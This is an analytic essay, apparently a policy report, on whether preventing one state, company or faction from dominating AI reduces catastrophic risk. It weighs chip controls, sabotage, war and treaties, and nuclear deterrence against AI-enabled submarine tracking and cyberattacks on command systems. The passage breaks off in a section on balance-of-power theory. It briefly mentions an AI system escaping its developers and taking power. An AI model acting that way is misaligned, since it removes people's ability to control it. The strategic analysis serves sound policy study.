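# Does preventing any single actor from dominating AI make the world more stable or less?

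## What dominance, prevention and stability mean here

Several companies and at least one government are trying to build artificial intelligence (AI) that can do most of the mental work people do. Some of them believe that whoever succeeds first could gain a lasting advantage over everyone else. If one developer or state pulls well ahead, its rivals must decide whether to stop it. They can try to catch up, cut off its supplies, sabotage its project, go to war or negotiate. Acting might prevent a tyranny, or it might cause harm by starting a war or a reckless race.

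Policymakers already face this choice. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as competent people. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), written by Jacob Stokes for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, urges the United States to run an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue against racing because the United States could be overtaken anyway, the race could set off a war, and people could lose control of the systems they were hurrying to build.

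### Dominance and a mere lead

Here, AI dominance means a lead in AI that lets one actor impose its will on all others and keep them from catching up. A lead must do both to count as dominance. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet test of 1949, and this gave it power, but it did not keep the Soviet Union from catching up. Technical success also does not bring power by itself. CNAS points out that a state with AGI would still have to apply it to tasks that matter, at a lower cost than the alternatives, and that it might sometimes fail to do so.

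Analysts usually express a lead in months, and they can measure it backward or forward. The backward-looking gap is the time since the leader was where the follower is now. The forward-looking gap is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present position. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) put the backward-looking gap at 4.4 to 5.3 months for Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026. The post put the forward-looking gap at eight and a half to nine months for the two fastest-improving Chinese developers, counted from the April release of Mythos Preview, a model by the American company Anthropic. A rival worried about dominance needs the forward-looking estimate, though it is uncertain, because dominance would mean that this gap never closes.

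The reason usually given for why the gap might never close is intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research without people and each generation builds the next, so a small head start grows. This could lead to superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

An actor can also have a wide lead in one field and none in another. Kimi K3 beat the best American models at building web pages. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by the British and American governments' AI testing bodies, found that it reached step 17 on average in a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5. The cyberattack result matters much more for coercing other states.

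The dominant actor may be a state, a company, or a faction within a state, such as a group of officials who control the most capable systems and turn them against their own government. The remedy depends on which it is. Withholding chips from a foreign country does nothing to stop a company at home, and a treaty between governments does not bind a faction that plans to seize one of those governments. If an AI system escapes its developers and takes power, that counts here as loss of control rather than dominance, although the result might look much the same to the people living under it.

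### Five means of prevention

Keeping pace is the mildest way to prevent dominance. Rivals build their own comparable systems by spending more or by copying the leader. For example, CNAS recommends that Washington prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first.

Containment goes further and slows a rival by withholding chips, tools, knowledge or investment, without attacking it. American limits on chip sales to China are the best-known case. CNAS's *Sharper* (2026), a digest of the think tank's work, includes a proposal by Janet Egan and Michelle Nie to tighten the supply of chipmaking machines as well.

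Sabotage is deliberate damage to a rival's AI project, covert or open, short of general war. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed deterrence regime, relies on the threat of sabotage. Open attack is military force on a scale that risks general war. It is preventive if the attacker strikes because it expects the rival to be stronger later, and preemptive if it strikes because it thinks the rival is about to strike. A missile strike on a single data centre could be either sabotage or open attack, depending on how the victim responds.

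Agreement comes last on the list, although it uses the least force, because unlike the other methods it requires the leader's consent. The parties might agree to limit what they build, to pause, or to let one another inspect their work.

A conclusion about one of these methods may not hold for another. If chip controls leaked so badly that they achieved little, that would not count against a treaty with good inspection. Sabotage might work once but make later inspections impossible, because the target would no longer let outsiders into its laboratories. Policy writers already differ on which methods they favour. Rendall and colleagues reject racing and favour cooperation on safety. CNAS wants to keep American technology out of China's AI development but also to open diplomatic channels with Beijing.

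The effect of prevention also depends on who attempts it. A leader that contains a follower lowers the follower's chance of dominating AI but may raise its own. Someone who fears dominance by any actor has to count both effects.

### Stability and catastrophe

"More stable" can refer to crisis stability, race stability, or the durability of an order. Crisis stability means that neither state gains by striking first when tension is high. Race stability means that neither state feels driven to speed up because the other might. The durability of an order is how long a given distribution of power lasts.

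One of these kinds of stability can exist without the others. Two states whose nuclear forces would survive a first strike have little reason to shoot first, but they may still spend heavily on AI because they fear each other. Even after states stop racing, they may be in great danger if each could cripple the other's command systems by moving first. A single dominant power could end both the crises and the race, and its rule could last for centuries.

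Crisis stability also depends on what each side believes. AI capabilities are harder to count than planes or missiles, as Rendall and colleagues observe, so two governments can assess the same balance of power and each conclude it would win. Even an unfounded fear of a disarming strike could make a state quick to fire.

Catastrophic risk is the chance of disaster on a very large scale, whether through war, loss of control over AI, misuse or tyranny. It is distinct from instability. A stable order can be a tyranny, in which case its stability is part of what is wrong with it. An unstable period can also pass without disaster, as the Cuban missile crisis did in 1962. Nor is a long calm strong evidence of safety. A war with a one per cent chance each year would probably not break out in any given thirty years, but it would more likely than not break out within a century. Rendall and colleagues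 complain that states and societies treat nuclear deterrence as if it will succeed forever because it has succeeded so far.

### The accounting rule

To judge prevention, compare the risk of catastrophe with it and without it. Let p be the chance that someone achieves dominance if nobody tries to prevent it. Let H be the risk of catastrophe if someone dominates, and M the risk if no one does. Without prevention the total risk is

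p × H + (1 − p) × M.

Prevention lowers the chance of dominance by d and adds a risk of its own, W. The total becomes

(p − d) × H + (1 − p + d) × M + W.

Subtracting the second line from the first cancels p and leaves the reduction in risk, d × (H − M) − W. Prevention therefore helps only if d × (H − M) is greater than W.

With invented numbers of d = 0.2, H = 0.30 and M = 0.20, prevention reduces risk by 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.02 before W is counted, so W must stay below two percentage points for total risk to fall. If the chance of dominance was originally one half, total risk falls from 25 per cent to 23 per cent, plus W. Cutting the chance of dominance by 20 percentage points lowers risk by only two points because a world without dominance is still dangerous, though somewhat less so.

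The result is sensitive to the gap between H and M, as other invented values show.

| d | H | M | Largest W at which prevention breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 8 points |
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 2 points |
| 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.5 points |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 | −2 points |

In the last row, M exceeds H, so even prevention with no downsides of its own does harm, because it makes the safer outcome less likely. This case is plausible because a world without a dominant power still contains many developers and many dangerous systems, including those of developers behind the leaders. Kimi K3 was well behind the leaders in the British and American tests, but it still completed the whole simulated network attack in one attempt out of ten, and its safeguards did not prevent the attempts.

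W covers every risk that prevention creates, including any rise in H or M. Suppose that keeping pace makes all developers hurry, which raises M from 0.20 to 0.23. In the worked example, the chance that no one dominates is now 0.7, so the hurry adds 0.7 × 0.03 = 0.021 to W, slightly more than the whole gain. W can also be negative. An agreement that slowed everyone's riskiest work would lower the danger directly, and might be worth having even if it did little to prevent dominance. d can be negative too, as when a leader contains a follower and so secures its own dominance.

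The formula leaves two matters to judgement. H depends on who would dominate, and officials in Washington and Beijing will give different figures for an American victory. The rule also counts a war from which the survivors recover the same as a tyranny that never ends. Anyone who thinks the tyranny far worse would need to give it more weight, which raises H wherever dominance is likely to be despotic.

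### The frontier in late 2026

Three American companies hold the frontier, meaning the most capable AI systems and the few developers able to build them. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes it as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, while in China dozens of companies build competitive models. On an index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon score 62. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is twelfth with 47, according to 祁 (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American large models ahead again?"). The race had looked much closer when Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the gap between top American and Chinese models had almost closed, and when Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026)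 in July. Part of the change since then comes from how the models are tested. When Artificial Analysis (2026) switched to harder and mostly private tests in October, the gap between the best models overall and the best open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run, grew from 3 points to 12. 祁 notes that the same Kimi model had ranked fourth on the old version, and thinks the new tests exposed weaknesses that the old ones missed. Estimates of the Chinese lag in months have changed less. Epoch AI, a research group, found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months from 2023 to early 2026, with a range of four to fourteen, and CAISI, the American government's testing centre, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind in May 2026. Half a year or more is a fair summary for released models, but the true gap may be wider if, as scaling01 suspects, American companies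 are holding back their strongest systems.

Analysts disagree about whether China is racing to superintelligence. *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), by the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, argued that there was little evidence of a Chinese AGI effort directed from the top and that talk of a race served Western corporate interests, though he conceded that he could not see into China's defence sector. *Does China Care About AGI?* (2026), by Kyle Chan of the American research institute RAND, reached a similar view. It noted that Chinese policy documents rarely mention AGI, although the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek names it as the company's goal. Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation argued in 2025 that AGI had become central to Beijing's strategy, but he relied heavily on documents that use a Chinese term which can mean either AGI or "general-purpose AI". Stokes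 takes a middle position in the CNAS report, arguing that AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities but does not guide the Chinese AI community as it guides Silicon Valley, and may never do so. In January 2025 two scholars at China's National Defense University asked in the military's official newspaper whether AGI might become the ultimate deterrent, and urged readers to consider how to guard against a surprise strike by an adversary's AGI. Present evidence favours the sceptics on state policy, but it reveals little about secret programmes or what Beijing will do next year. If the sceptics are right, d is small for measures aimed at a Chinese bid for dominance, and those measures could persuade Beijing to start racing.

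## Whether a lead in AI can become dominance, and whether attack or defence gains

Preventing dominance is urgent only if a lead in AI can produce it. The argument that it can depends on three steps. A developer's lead of months over its rivals becomes a large gap in capability, the gap becomes wealth or weapons, and these give the developer a power that no rival can resist. If any step fails, the developer may be rich or well armed but does not dominate. If each step had an even chance of happening once the previous one had, the lead would produce dominance one time in eight.

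*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which proposed MAIM, distinguishes two kinds of military advantage that AI might bring. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue its adversaries while their nuclear deterrents still worked. A "strategic monopoly" would also upset the nuclear balance and leave rivals at the leader's mercy. Only a strategic monopoly would be dominance as defined here, because a rival that can still destroy the leader's cities can refuse its gravest demands. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence.

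### From months to multiples

The value of a head start depends on how fast capability grows. If capability doubles every T months, a developer that is L months ahead is 2^(L/T) times as capable as the follower. The table shows this ratio for leads of six and nine months. The nine-month lead is close to scaling01's forward-looking estimate for the fastest Chinese developers.

| Capability doubles every | Six-month lead | Nine-month lead |
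|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 times ahead | 1.7 times ahead |
| 6 months | 2 times | 2.8 times |
| 3 months | 4 times | 8 times |
| 1 month | 64 times | 512 times |

Fast growth makes a lead large without making it last. While both sides grow at the same rate, the ratio between their capabilities stays fixed. The ratio grows if the leader speeds up first, as it would with intelligence recursion. Suppose capability doubles every six months until AI can do AI research alone, and every month after that. A leader that reaches this point six months early has twice the follower's capability. By the time the follower reaches it, the leader has doubled six more times and is 64 times as capable.

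Now suppose the burst lasts only three months before some bottleneck returns growth to its old pace. The leader's advantage rises to about 11 times and stays there until the follower begins its own burst, which brings the advantage back to two times after three months. Nobody knows how far recursion can go before it meets a limit, so it might give a lasting lead or a window of a few months.

Sixty-four times the research output would also not mean 64 times the power. If military strength rose with the square root of research output, for example, the leader would be eight times as strong.

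A short window could be enough if the leader can use it in time. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this with two AI systems, one of which tries to disempower the other for good. The attack takes a time AT to prepare, the defence takes DT, and the second system starts later by a lag LT. The first system prevails if

AT < LT + DT.

In one of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's examples, the first system's attack takes 30 units of time. The defence takes 3 after an average lag of 15, so it is usually ready at about 18, well before the attack, and the first system has only a 0.3 per cent chance of prevailing. If the average lag is 60 and the attack takes 6, the first system prevails almost every time. They tentatively favour parameter values that produce a single winner.

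The model assumes that the second system cannot start on its defence until it has caught up. States can often start sooner, because many defences need no advanced AI and some already exist. In those cases the lag no longer matters, and the attack succeeds only if it takes less time than the defence.

### What shortens a lead

Followers rarely have to repeat all of a leader's work. They can read published methods, hire people who know the unpublished ones, steal a model outright, or train their own model on the leader's outputs (distillation). An essay in Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* suggests that China may be putting its resources elsewhere because it expects to imitate frontier models later and sell them cheaply. Copying matters most when growth is fast. With monthly doubling, a theft that cut a six-month lead to two months would reduce the leader's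 advantage from 64-fold to fourfold.

But rivals need access to a system to copy it. If a company keeps its best system in-house, outsiders have no outputs to train on, and better security would make theft harder. A leader in the middle of recursive self-improvement would have good reason to do both. So the ease with which rivals have followed released models is weak evidence of how well they could follow a secret one.

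Experiments and factories also slow the leader. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon gives the example of a brilliant AI design for drone swarms. The leader must still build the factories, make thousands of small design and policy choices, and train a military to use the result. If production takes three years for everyone, a six-month lead in design becomes a six-month lead in weapons, and the rival can watch the leader build its factories.

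AI might shorten the production stage too. Fearon himself suggests that the most important military advantage from AI could go to the country that uses it to make its defence industry radically more efficient than any other's. He expects that to depend more on how well the country's government and society work than on the quality of its AI.

### From capability to wealth and weapons

In CNAS's report on superpowers and AGI, Stokes proposes five mechanisms through which AGI could change the balance between the United States and China:

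- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- influence over the global information environment
- new military capabilities
- large-scale misalignment or loss of control
- political effects that follow from the rest

None of these brings dominance automatically, and some could hurt the leader. Loss of control would probably first harm the country where it happened. Upheaval at home could weaken a state just as its technology pulled ahead, which is one reason Stokes recommends programmes to cushion AGI's effects on society.

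Economic growth is the simplest route to power. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that AI agents turn capital into labour, so a country's strength would come to depend on how many advanced chips it has and how good its AI is. A much larger economy can buy a much larger army. Since 1945, however, greater wealth has not enabled any country to conquer a nuclear-armed state. Fearon points out that North Korea is quite secure against invasion, even though its economy is minuscule and its population is 7 per cent of that of the United States. Its government has also kept building nuclear weapons despite years of American pressure.

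Fearon thinks it fanciful that AI could persuade huge majorities of whatever its owner wanted. He expects more division and distrust instead, which would damage many countries without giving anyone control of them.

A lead in AI could become dominance most directly through new military capabilities. Hendrycks and colleagues see superintelligence as a way to speed up all later military innovation, so that a leader would gain many new weapons at once. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, however, argues that political and military realities make each of AGI's two advantages over human commanders, better decisions and faster ones, less revolutionary than it sounds.

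In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the RAND analyst Mazarr doubts that there will be any sudden leap. Mazarr expects superintelligence to come through many small steps, to reach some fields long before others, and to depend on several technical approaches. Biology and strategic decision-making, for instance, may be too complex and too subject to chance for even a superintelligence to master quickly. Many gains would take years to have practical effects, because people must test discoveries and manufacture goods. If so, there would be no single moment at which one country could impose its will on the rest.

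Kimi K3's mixed results support the view that AI advances unevenly. But an uneven advance would still be dangerous if the leader pulled ahead in a field that decided wars. Progress in small steps can also be fast, since six monthly doublings would multiply capability by 64. Mazarr's strongest point is that the delay between discovery and use gives rivals time to respond, even if research advances quickly.

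### How the balance changes with scale

Whether rivals could resist depends on the offence-defence balance, which is the cost of attacking successfully compared with the cost of defending. In *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis wrote that attack might be easier because money spent on attacking achieves more than money spent on defending, or because whoever moves first gains an advantage. He argued that easier attack worsens the security dilemma, because each state's efforts to protect itself threaten the others more and striking early looks more attractive. States can protect themselves while frightening their neighbours less when defence is easier.

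Later writers have qualified this. Van Evera, who studied how the balance causes wars, observes that conquering is almost never easier than defending, so "offence dominant" usually means only that attack is easier than normal. The model in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* suggests that a middling advantage for attack is worst for states, because they must arm heavily to deter one another and the wars that break out anyway are large. A very strong advantage for attack makes war more likely but also shorter and less destructive. That result concerns the welfare of states in general. By this report's standard, a short war that did little damage would still be a catastrophe if it ended in one state's permanent rule.

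Analysts often express the balance between attack and defence as a fixed ratio. If an attacker must spend $3 million to beat a defender who has spent $1 million, the balance is 3 to 1. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) shows that this ratio can change just because both sides spend more. This matters for AI because it may let everyone do far more of what they already do.

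One of their models concerns software flaws. Imagine a system with N flaws that nobody has found. The attacker makes an effort A and the defender an effort D, and each unit of effort turns up one flaw at random until none remain. The attacker gains a usable flaw only if the defender has missed it. The expected number of usable flaws is

min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N.

With ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, the formula gives these results:

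| Effort by each side | Usable flaws for the attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |

When attackers and defenders put little effort into finding flaws, they tend to find different ones, so extra effort by both helps the attacker. Once effort is high, the defender has found nearly all the flaws and little remains to exploit. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

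They find the same pattern in ground invasions, where an attacker can mass its troops at a few points while the defender must guard the whole front. Suppose a front has ten points of attack, each with room for one unit of troops, and the attacker needs twice the defender's local strength to break through. If each side has one unit in total, the attacker sends all of it to one point, where it meets a tenth of a unit, and 0.8 of a unit gets through. With three units each, 1.2 units get through. With five each, the defender has half a unit at every point and no attackers get through.

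AI that finds flaws easily would therefore help attackers at first. It could later help defenders, but only if they found most of their flaws faster than new software added more. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that attackers and defenders using similar tools will tend to find the same flaws, which the defender can then fix. This may bring the shift towards defence sooner.

All this assumes that both sides scale up together, which they wouldn't if one had a large AI lead. If the leader finds all ten flaws and the follower finds only one, the leader can exploit the nine that the follower missed. The model is therefore reassuring if good tools spread, but alarming if a single actor has them.

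Fearon guesses that AI will favour the defence on conventional battlefields once more than one state has it, because attackers must cross open ground, where better sensors and targeting expose them. He adds that widespread hacking might discourage complex operations by making every commander less sure they will work. He also allows for a worse case, in which one side can root out every intruder from its own networks while disabling the other side's, which could give attackers a great advantage for a time.

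### Whether the nuclear deterrent would hold

A nuclear deterrent depends on a secure second strike, the ability to suffer a nuclear attack and still answer with a devastating one. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment described three threats to this ability. A state could try to destroy a rival's whole arsenal at once, in what strategists call a splendid first strike. It could also cut the links between the rival's leaders and their weapons, or build missile defences to stop whatever the rival still launches.

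Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI might help with all of these. It might make the ocean "transparent" so submarines could not hide, pinpoint mobile missile launchers, confuse an enemy with elaborate deceptions, or produce a missile shield that works. They do not estimate what each of these would cost or how likely it is.

Fearon replies that the attacker needs to be nearly certain of success and cannot be. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would all have to work as planned at the same time, in an operation that nobody can rehearse against the real target. Simple arithmetic supports him. If a rival has 300 weapons and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently, the chance of destroying them all is about 5 per cent. At 99.9 per cent it is about 74 per cent, which still leaves about a one in four chance of losing at least one city. Meanwhile, the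 rival would be adding decoys, dispersing its forces and finding new ways to deliver its weapons.

**Submarines.** Recent technical work mostly supports Fearon here. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, concludes that Chinese, Russian and American missile submarines will probably remain reliable for 20 years and beyond. Better sensors, underwater drones and data processing help a navy guard waters near its own coast sooner than they help it search distant ones. Russia and China keep their missile submarines close to home, where ships, aircraft and mines can protect them. American submarines have tens of millions of square kilometres in which to hide. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, found that AI that processes passive sonar data is the only technology in the debate that improves detection. That improvement is gradual, and Sanchez thinks a threat to the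 submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades.

Other analysts disagree. ANU School of Cybernetics' *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent?* (2020) reports a 30-year forecast, led by Roger Bradbury of the Australian National University, which concluded that missile submarines would probably lose their advantages. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, imagines radar satellites that search for the wakes of submarines, laser satellites that see down to 200 metres in clear weather, and underwater drones that follow whatever the satellites find. This contradicts Sanchez, who also considered space-based sensors and did not find that they help. Sanchez examined the technologies more closely but judged those now in prospect, while Pimpale argues that AI will make enormous numbers of them affordable.

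Governments are trying to track submarines. In *China's burgoening undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*, Graham and Singer describe a five-layer Chinese sensor network, running from the seabed to space, that is meant to expose American and allied submarines in the western Pacific. Even if it works there, it would not cover most of the world's oceans.

The United States has held a temporary advantage before. From the 1960s to the 1980s it was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than its own and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. Winter-Levy says that its tracking was never good enough to make a splendid first strike possible. A single submarine that escaped could carry as many as 200 warheads.

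**Mobile launchers.** Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks. AI is well suited to finding them, because satellites already collect more images than human analysts can study, and there are plenty of pictures of the trucks to learn from. Even partial success would shrink the area an attacker had to bombard. But crews have cheap defences that don't require advanced AI. They can move at night or under cloud, stretch netting over roads, drive faster and build decoys. MacDonald (2023), in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, argues that earlier research vastly underestimated how hard the launchers are to track because it assumed the crews would operate badly. The searcher could still gain the advantage for a time if crews were slow to change their habits.

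**Missile defence.** If both sides built more missiles and interceptors in proportion, more of a retaliating state's missiles would get through, making nuclear retaliation more certain and strengthening deterrence. Garfinkel and Dafoe use a simple model of missiles fired at a ship, in which the defender shares its interceptors evenly among the incoming missiles. With A missiles and D interceptors, and a chance P that each interceptor hits its target, the expected number of missiles that get through is A × (1 − P)^(D/A). If interceptors work 90 per cent of the time, 10 out of 100 missiles get past 100 interceptors, and 100 out of 1,000 get past 1,000.

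Pimpale argues that AI could make missile defence cheaper than attack. A missile that costs $1 million to build might need a $10 million interceptor to stop it, so the defender has to spend more than the attacker. Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s, and gives an example in which an interceptor's cost falls to $100,000 while the rival's missile still costs $1 million. For $1 billion each, one side could then buy 10,000 interceptors and the other 1,000 missiles. Even if each interceptor missed half the time, only about one missile would get through in this model.

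However, the example assumes a larger cut than the forecast does, because a fall from $10 million to $100,000 is hundredfold. A tenfold cut would bring the interceptor to $1 million, the same as the missile, and if interceptors worked 90 per cent of the time, 100 of the 1,000 missiles would get through.

Pimpale's evidence on costs also suggests a smaller saving. At the two launch companies whose accounts the article uses, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and development takes 28 to 48 per cent of spending, and administration and sales take about 21 to 22 per cent. If AI eliminated all these costs, 31 to 51 per cent of the old total would remain, a two- to threefold cut. Pimpale argues that components would get cheaper as well, since a device that costs over $100,000 may contain parts worth a few thousand. Cheaper components could add a good deal to the saving, but a tenfold cut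 would require eliminating most production costs too.

Decoys would make the shield even less effective. If each of the 1,000 missiles released nine convincing decoys, the 10,000 cheap interceptors would have one target each, and with a 50 per cent hit rate about 500 real warheads would arrive. AI might learn to tell the decoys apart, but Winter-Levy points out that it would need reliable data on them, which rivals have strong reasons to hide or falsify. A state could also bypass the shield. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defences could not intercept.

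The greatest uncertainty about nuclear deterrence concerns command systems, the networks that detect an attack and carry the order to retaliate. Winter-Levy thinks a cyberattack on these networks is the most plausible way for AI to weaken deterrence. The American network has more than 150 separate systems, so it almost certainly has flaws. Even an attack that only delayed the network could give the attacker time to strike submarines and launchers.

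But nuclear states keep several independent networks, and some parts use no digital technology. An intruder would probably need to stay undetected for a long time, and could not test its tools on the real system without seeming to start a war. Cutting off the leaders may also fail to prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter in which the prime minister may tell the commander to fire back if Britain has been destroyed. In the Cold War the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation if its leadership died. Outsiders know less about command and control than about any other part of the deterrent, so confident claims about whether it is vulnerable deserve less trust than similar claims about submarines.

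The evidence favours Fearon for the next decade or two. Pimpale shows that cost helps protect the deterrent and that a wide AI lead could erode it, but a disarming strike would need several very large projects to succeed at once, against a rival that could see many of them coming. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* starts from a position more favourable to AI and reaches a similar judgement, that a large technological lead might make a splendid first strike possible, though not certain enough to justify the risk.

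There is already some evidence that states respond as Fearon expects. The Center for Global Security Research (2026), part of an American nuclear weapons laboratory, summarised a 2025 workshop which concluded that Moscow and Beijing generally see the strategic balance moving in their favour. They have been modernising their forces so they can retaliate despite better American missile defences and precision weapons.

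Even a working nuclear deterrent would not fully protect against dominance. Nuclear threats are believable only when a state's vital interests are at risk. Fearon says nuclear weapons turn a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins, into an auction, which goes to the side willing to run the greater risk. An AI leader could therefore press its rivals on matters they care about less, and *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* raises the possibility of weakening a nuclear state in steps too small for any one to seem worth a war. Most countries have no nuclear weapons and would depend on allies. And missiles aimed at foreign cities would not stop a faction from using AI to seize its own government.

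### Which conversions hold, and why belief matters

A lead measured in months can be validly converted into a multiple of rivals' capability, but the size of that multiple depends on an unknown growth rate. A short lead becomes enormous if recursive self-improvement is fast, lasts a long time and stays secret, and it shrinks quickly if any of those conditions fails. The claim that greater capability brings more wealth and better weapons is well supported, though producing them would take longer than the research itself. The weakest step is from better weapons to a power that no major nuclear state could resist. AI would have to improve itself fast enough to outpace rivals' countermeasures in factories and at sea as well as on computers. That is possible, but no current evidence makes it likely. There are fewer obstacles to dominating countries without nuclear protection, or to a faction dominating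 its own country.

Leaders may still act on the fear of dominance. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024) states as fact that superintelligence will give a decisive economic and military advantage, and that the survival of the free world will be at stake. This claim gives officials who believe it a reason to race and rivals who hear it a reason to worry. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what decision-makers believe and expect, regardless of what the technology can actually do.

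Secrecy and the lack of any realistic test make such beliefs hard to correct. Neither side can prove whether a disarming strike would work. That uncertainty restrains the attacker, who needs to be nearly certain of success, but any doubt about surviving a strike is enough to frighten the defender. John Shanahan, a retired American general, warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that a state might lose confidence in its ability to retaliate if an adversary had AI that could reliably find missile submarines. Pimpale expects states that believe AI is weakening deterrence to build more warheads, allow less time for decisions and rely more on launching at the first warning, even before anyone has built the new weapons. Each of these steps would raise the risk of accidental war.

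So far the fear seems limited. Mazarr finds that American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there. He also finds that most reports say Chinese experts see a gradual contest in which wide use of AI matters as much as the best model. He accepts that a single, visible threshold on the way to superintelligence could change this.

Under the accounting rule, prevention can at most reduce the chance of dominance to zero. If the true chance is 5 per cent, and a world under a dominant power is ten percentage points more dangerous than one without, then preventing dominance completely lowers the overall risk by half a percentage point. Prevention also adds a risk, W, which is the same size even if the chance of dominance was exaggerated. A government that puts that chance at 50 per cent would accept a W up to ten times as large, and the rest of the world would bear that risk too.

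## What theories of international order say about one, two or many powers

Since the 1960s, scholars of international relations have argued about whether the world is safer with one great power, two or several. They wrote about armies and economies, but their theories bear on two quantities in the accounting rule: the chance that someone comes to dominate if nobody tries to prevent it, and the danger of a world in which no one dominates. Most of the theories start from anarchy, which in this field means only that no government stands above states. Each state must therefore look after its own safety.

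### Whether states combine against a leader

Balance-of-power theory assumes that states want at least to survive. A state strong enough to conquer the rest threatens all of them, so they share a reason to stop it. They can form an alliance or build up their own strength, including by copying the leader's weapons and methods. Waltz (1988), in *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, gives four examples: France under Louis XIV and Napoleon, and Germany under Wilhelm II and Hitler. In each case, a coalition formed and turned back a state that seemed about to become dangerously strong.

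If AI follows this pattern, other countries will pool their chips, researchers and stolen secrets against any country that comes close to dominance. Dominance would then be unlikely even without a policy to prevent it. But the theory predicts only that states will keep their independence, not that they will stay at peace. The coalitions beat Napoleon and Hitler only after years of war, and such wars count towards W, the risk that prevention adds.

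All four examples also come from modern Europe. Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007), in *The Balance of Power in World History*, tested the theory on places it was not designed to explain. Their eight case studies run from the Assyrian Middle East of 900 BCE to East Asia in 1900, and include ancient India, China, Greece and Rome. They examined whether states had tried to create a balance and whether one resulted. They counted an action as balancing only if it aimed to check a state that might control the whole system. One state repeatedly came to dominate. Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007), in *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, concluded from the same project that international systems have no general tendency towards balance.

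Kaufman and colleagues draw on several explanations for why balancing fails. Stopping a conqueror benefits every state, including those that do nothing, so each is tempted to leave the fighting to others. Some states join the stronger side for a share of the gains, and a conqueror can buy off its opponents one at a time. Governments may also misjudge who the main threat is, and resisting one would-be conqueror can make it easier for another to succeed. Balances last longer when new powers enter from the edges of the system, or when conquered peoples keep their identities and rebel.

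Ancient history is an imperfect guide to AI. In farming societies land was wealth, so conquest was profitable, and no state could respond to an invasion with nuclear weapons. But the temptation to leave others to resist a powerful state is not limited to farming societies. *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, which summarises a review of four books, concludes that the stronger versions of balance-of-power theory are inconsistent with the evidence. A weaker version might be consistent with it if it kept Waltz's account of the pressures on states but dropped his prediction that a balance will result.

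In modern history, states have responded differently to leading land powers and leading sea powers. *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* (Levy and Thompson 2007) reports that great powers regularly formed coalitions against land powers close to controlling Europe, but not against weaker leading land powers. Leading sea powers met much less resistance. *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (Levy and Thompson 2010), which covers five centuries, finds that as naval and global power became more concentrated, coalitions against the leader became fewer and smaller, and more states allied with it. Levy and Thompson argue that this is because sea powers want access to markets more than they want their neighbours' territory.

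An AI leader could resemble either kind. If it sold useful services abroad and claimed no territory, many governments would probably prefer to be its customers. They might balance against it only once it began to coerce them, and by then intelligence recursion could have made it too powerful to balance against. Balancing is therefore an obstacle to dominance, but it is too slow and unreliable to count on.

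### Two powers or many

Waltz thinks two great powers are safer than many. When there are many, each needs allies of roughly its own strength, so the most reckless can drag its allies into war. In 1914 Germany felt it had to follow Austria-Hungary, because if its ally collapsed, it would be alone in the middle of Europe. In 1956, by contrast, the United States could oppose Britain and France when they seized the Suez Canal, because it could hold off the Soviet Union without them.

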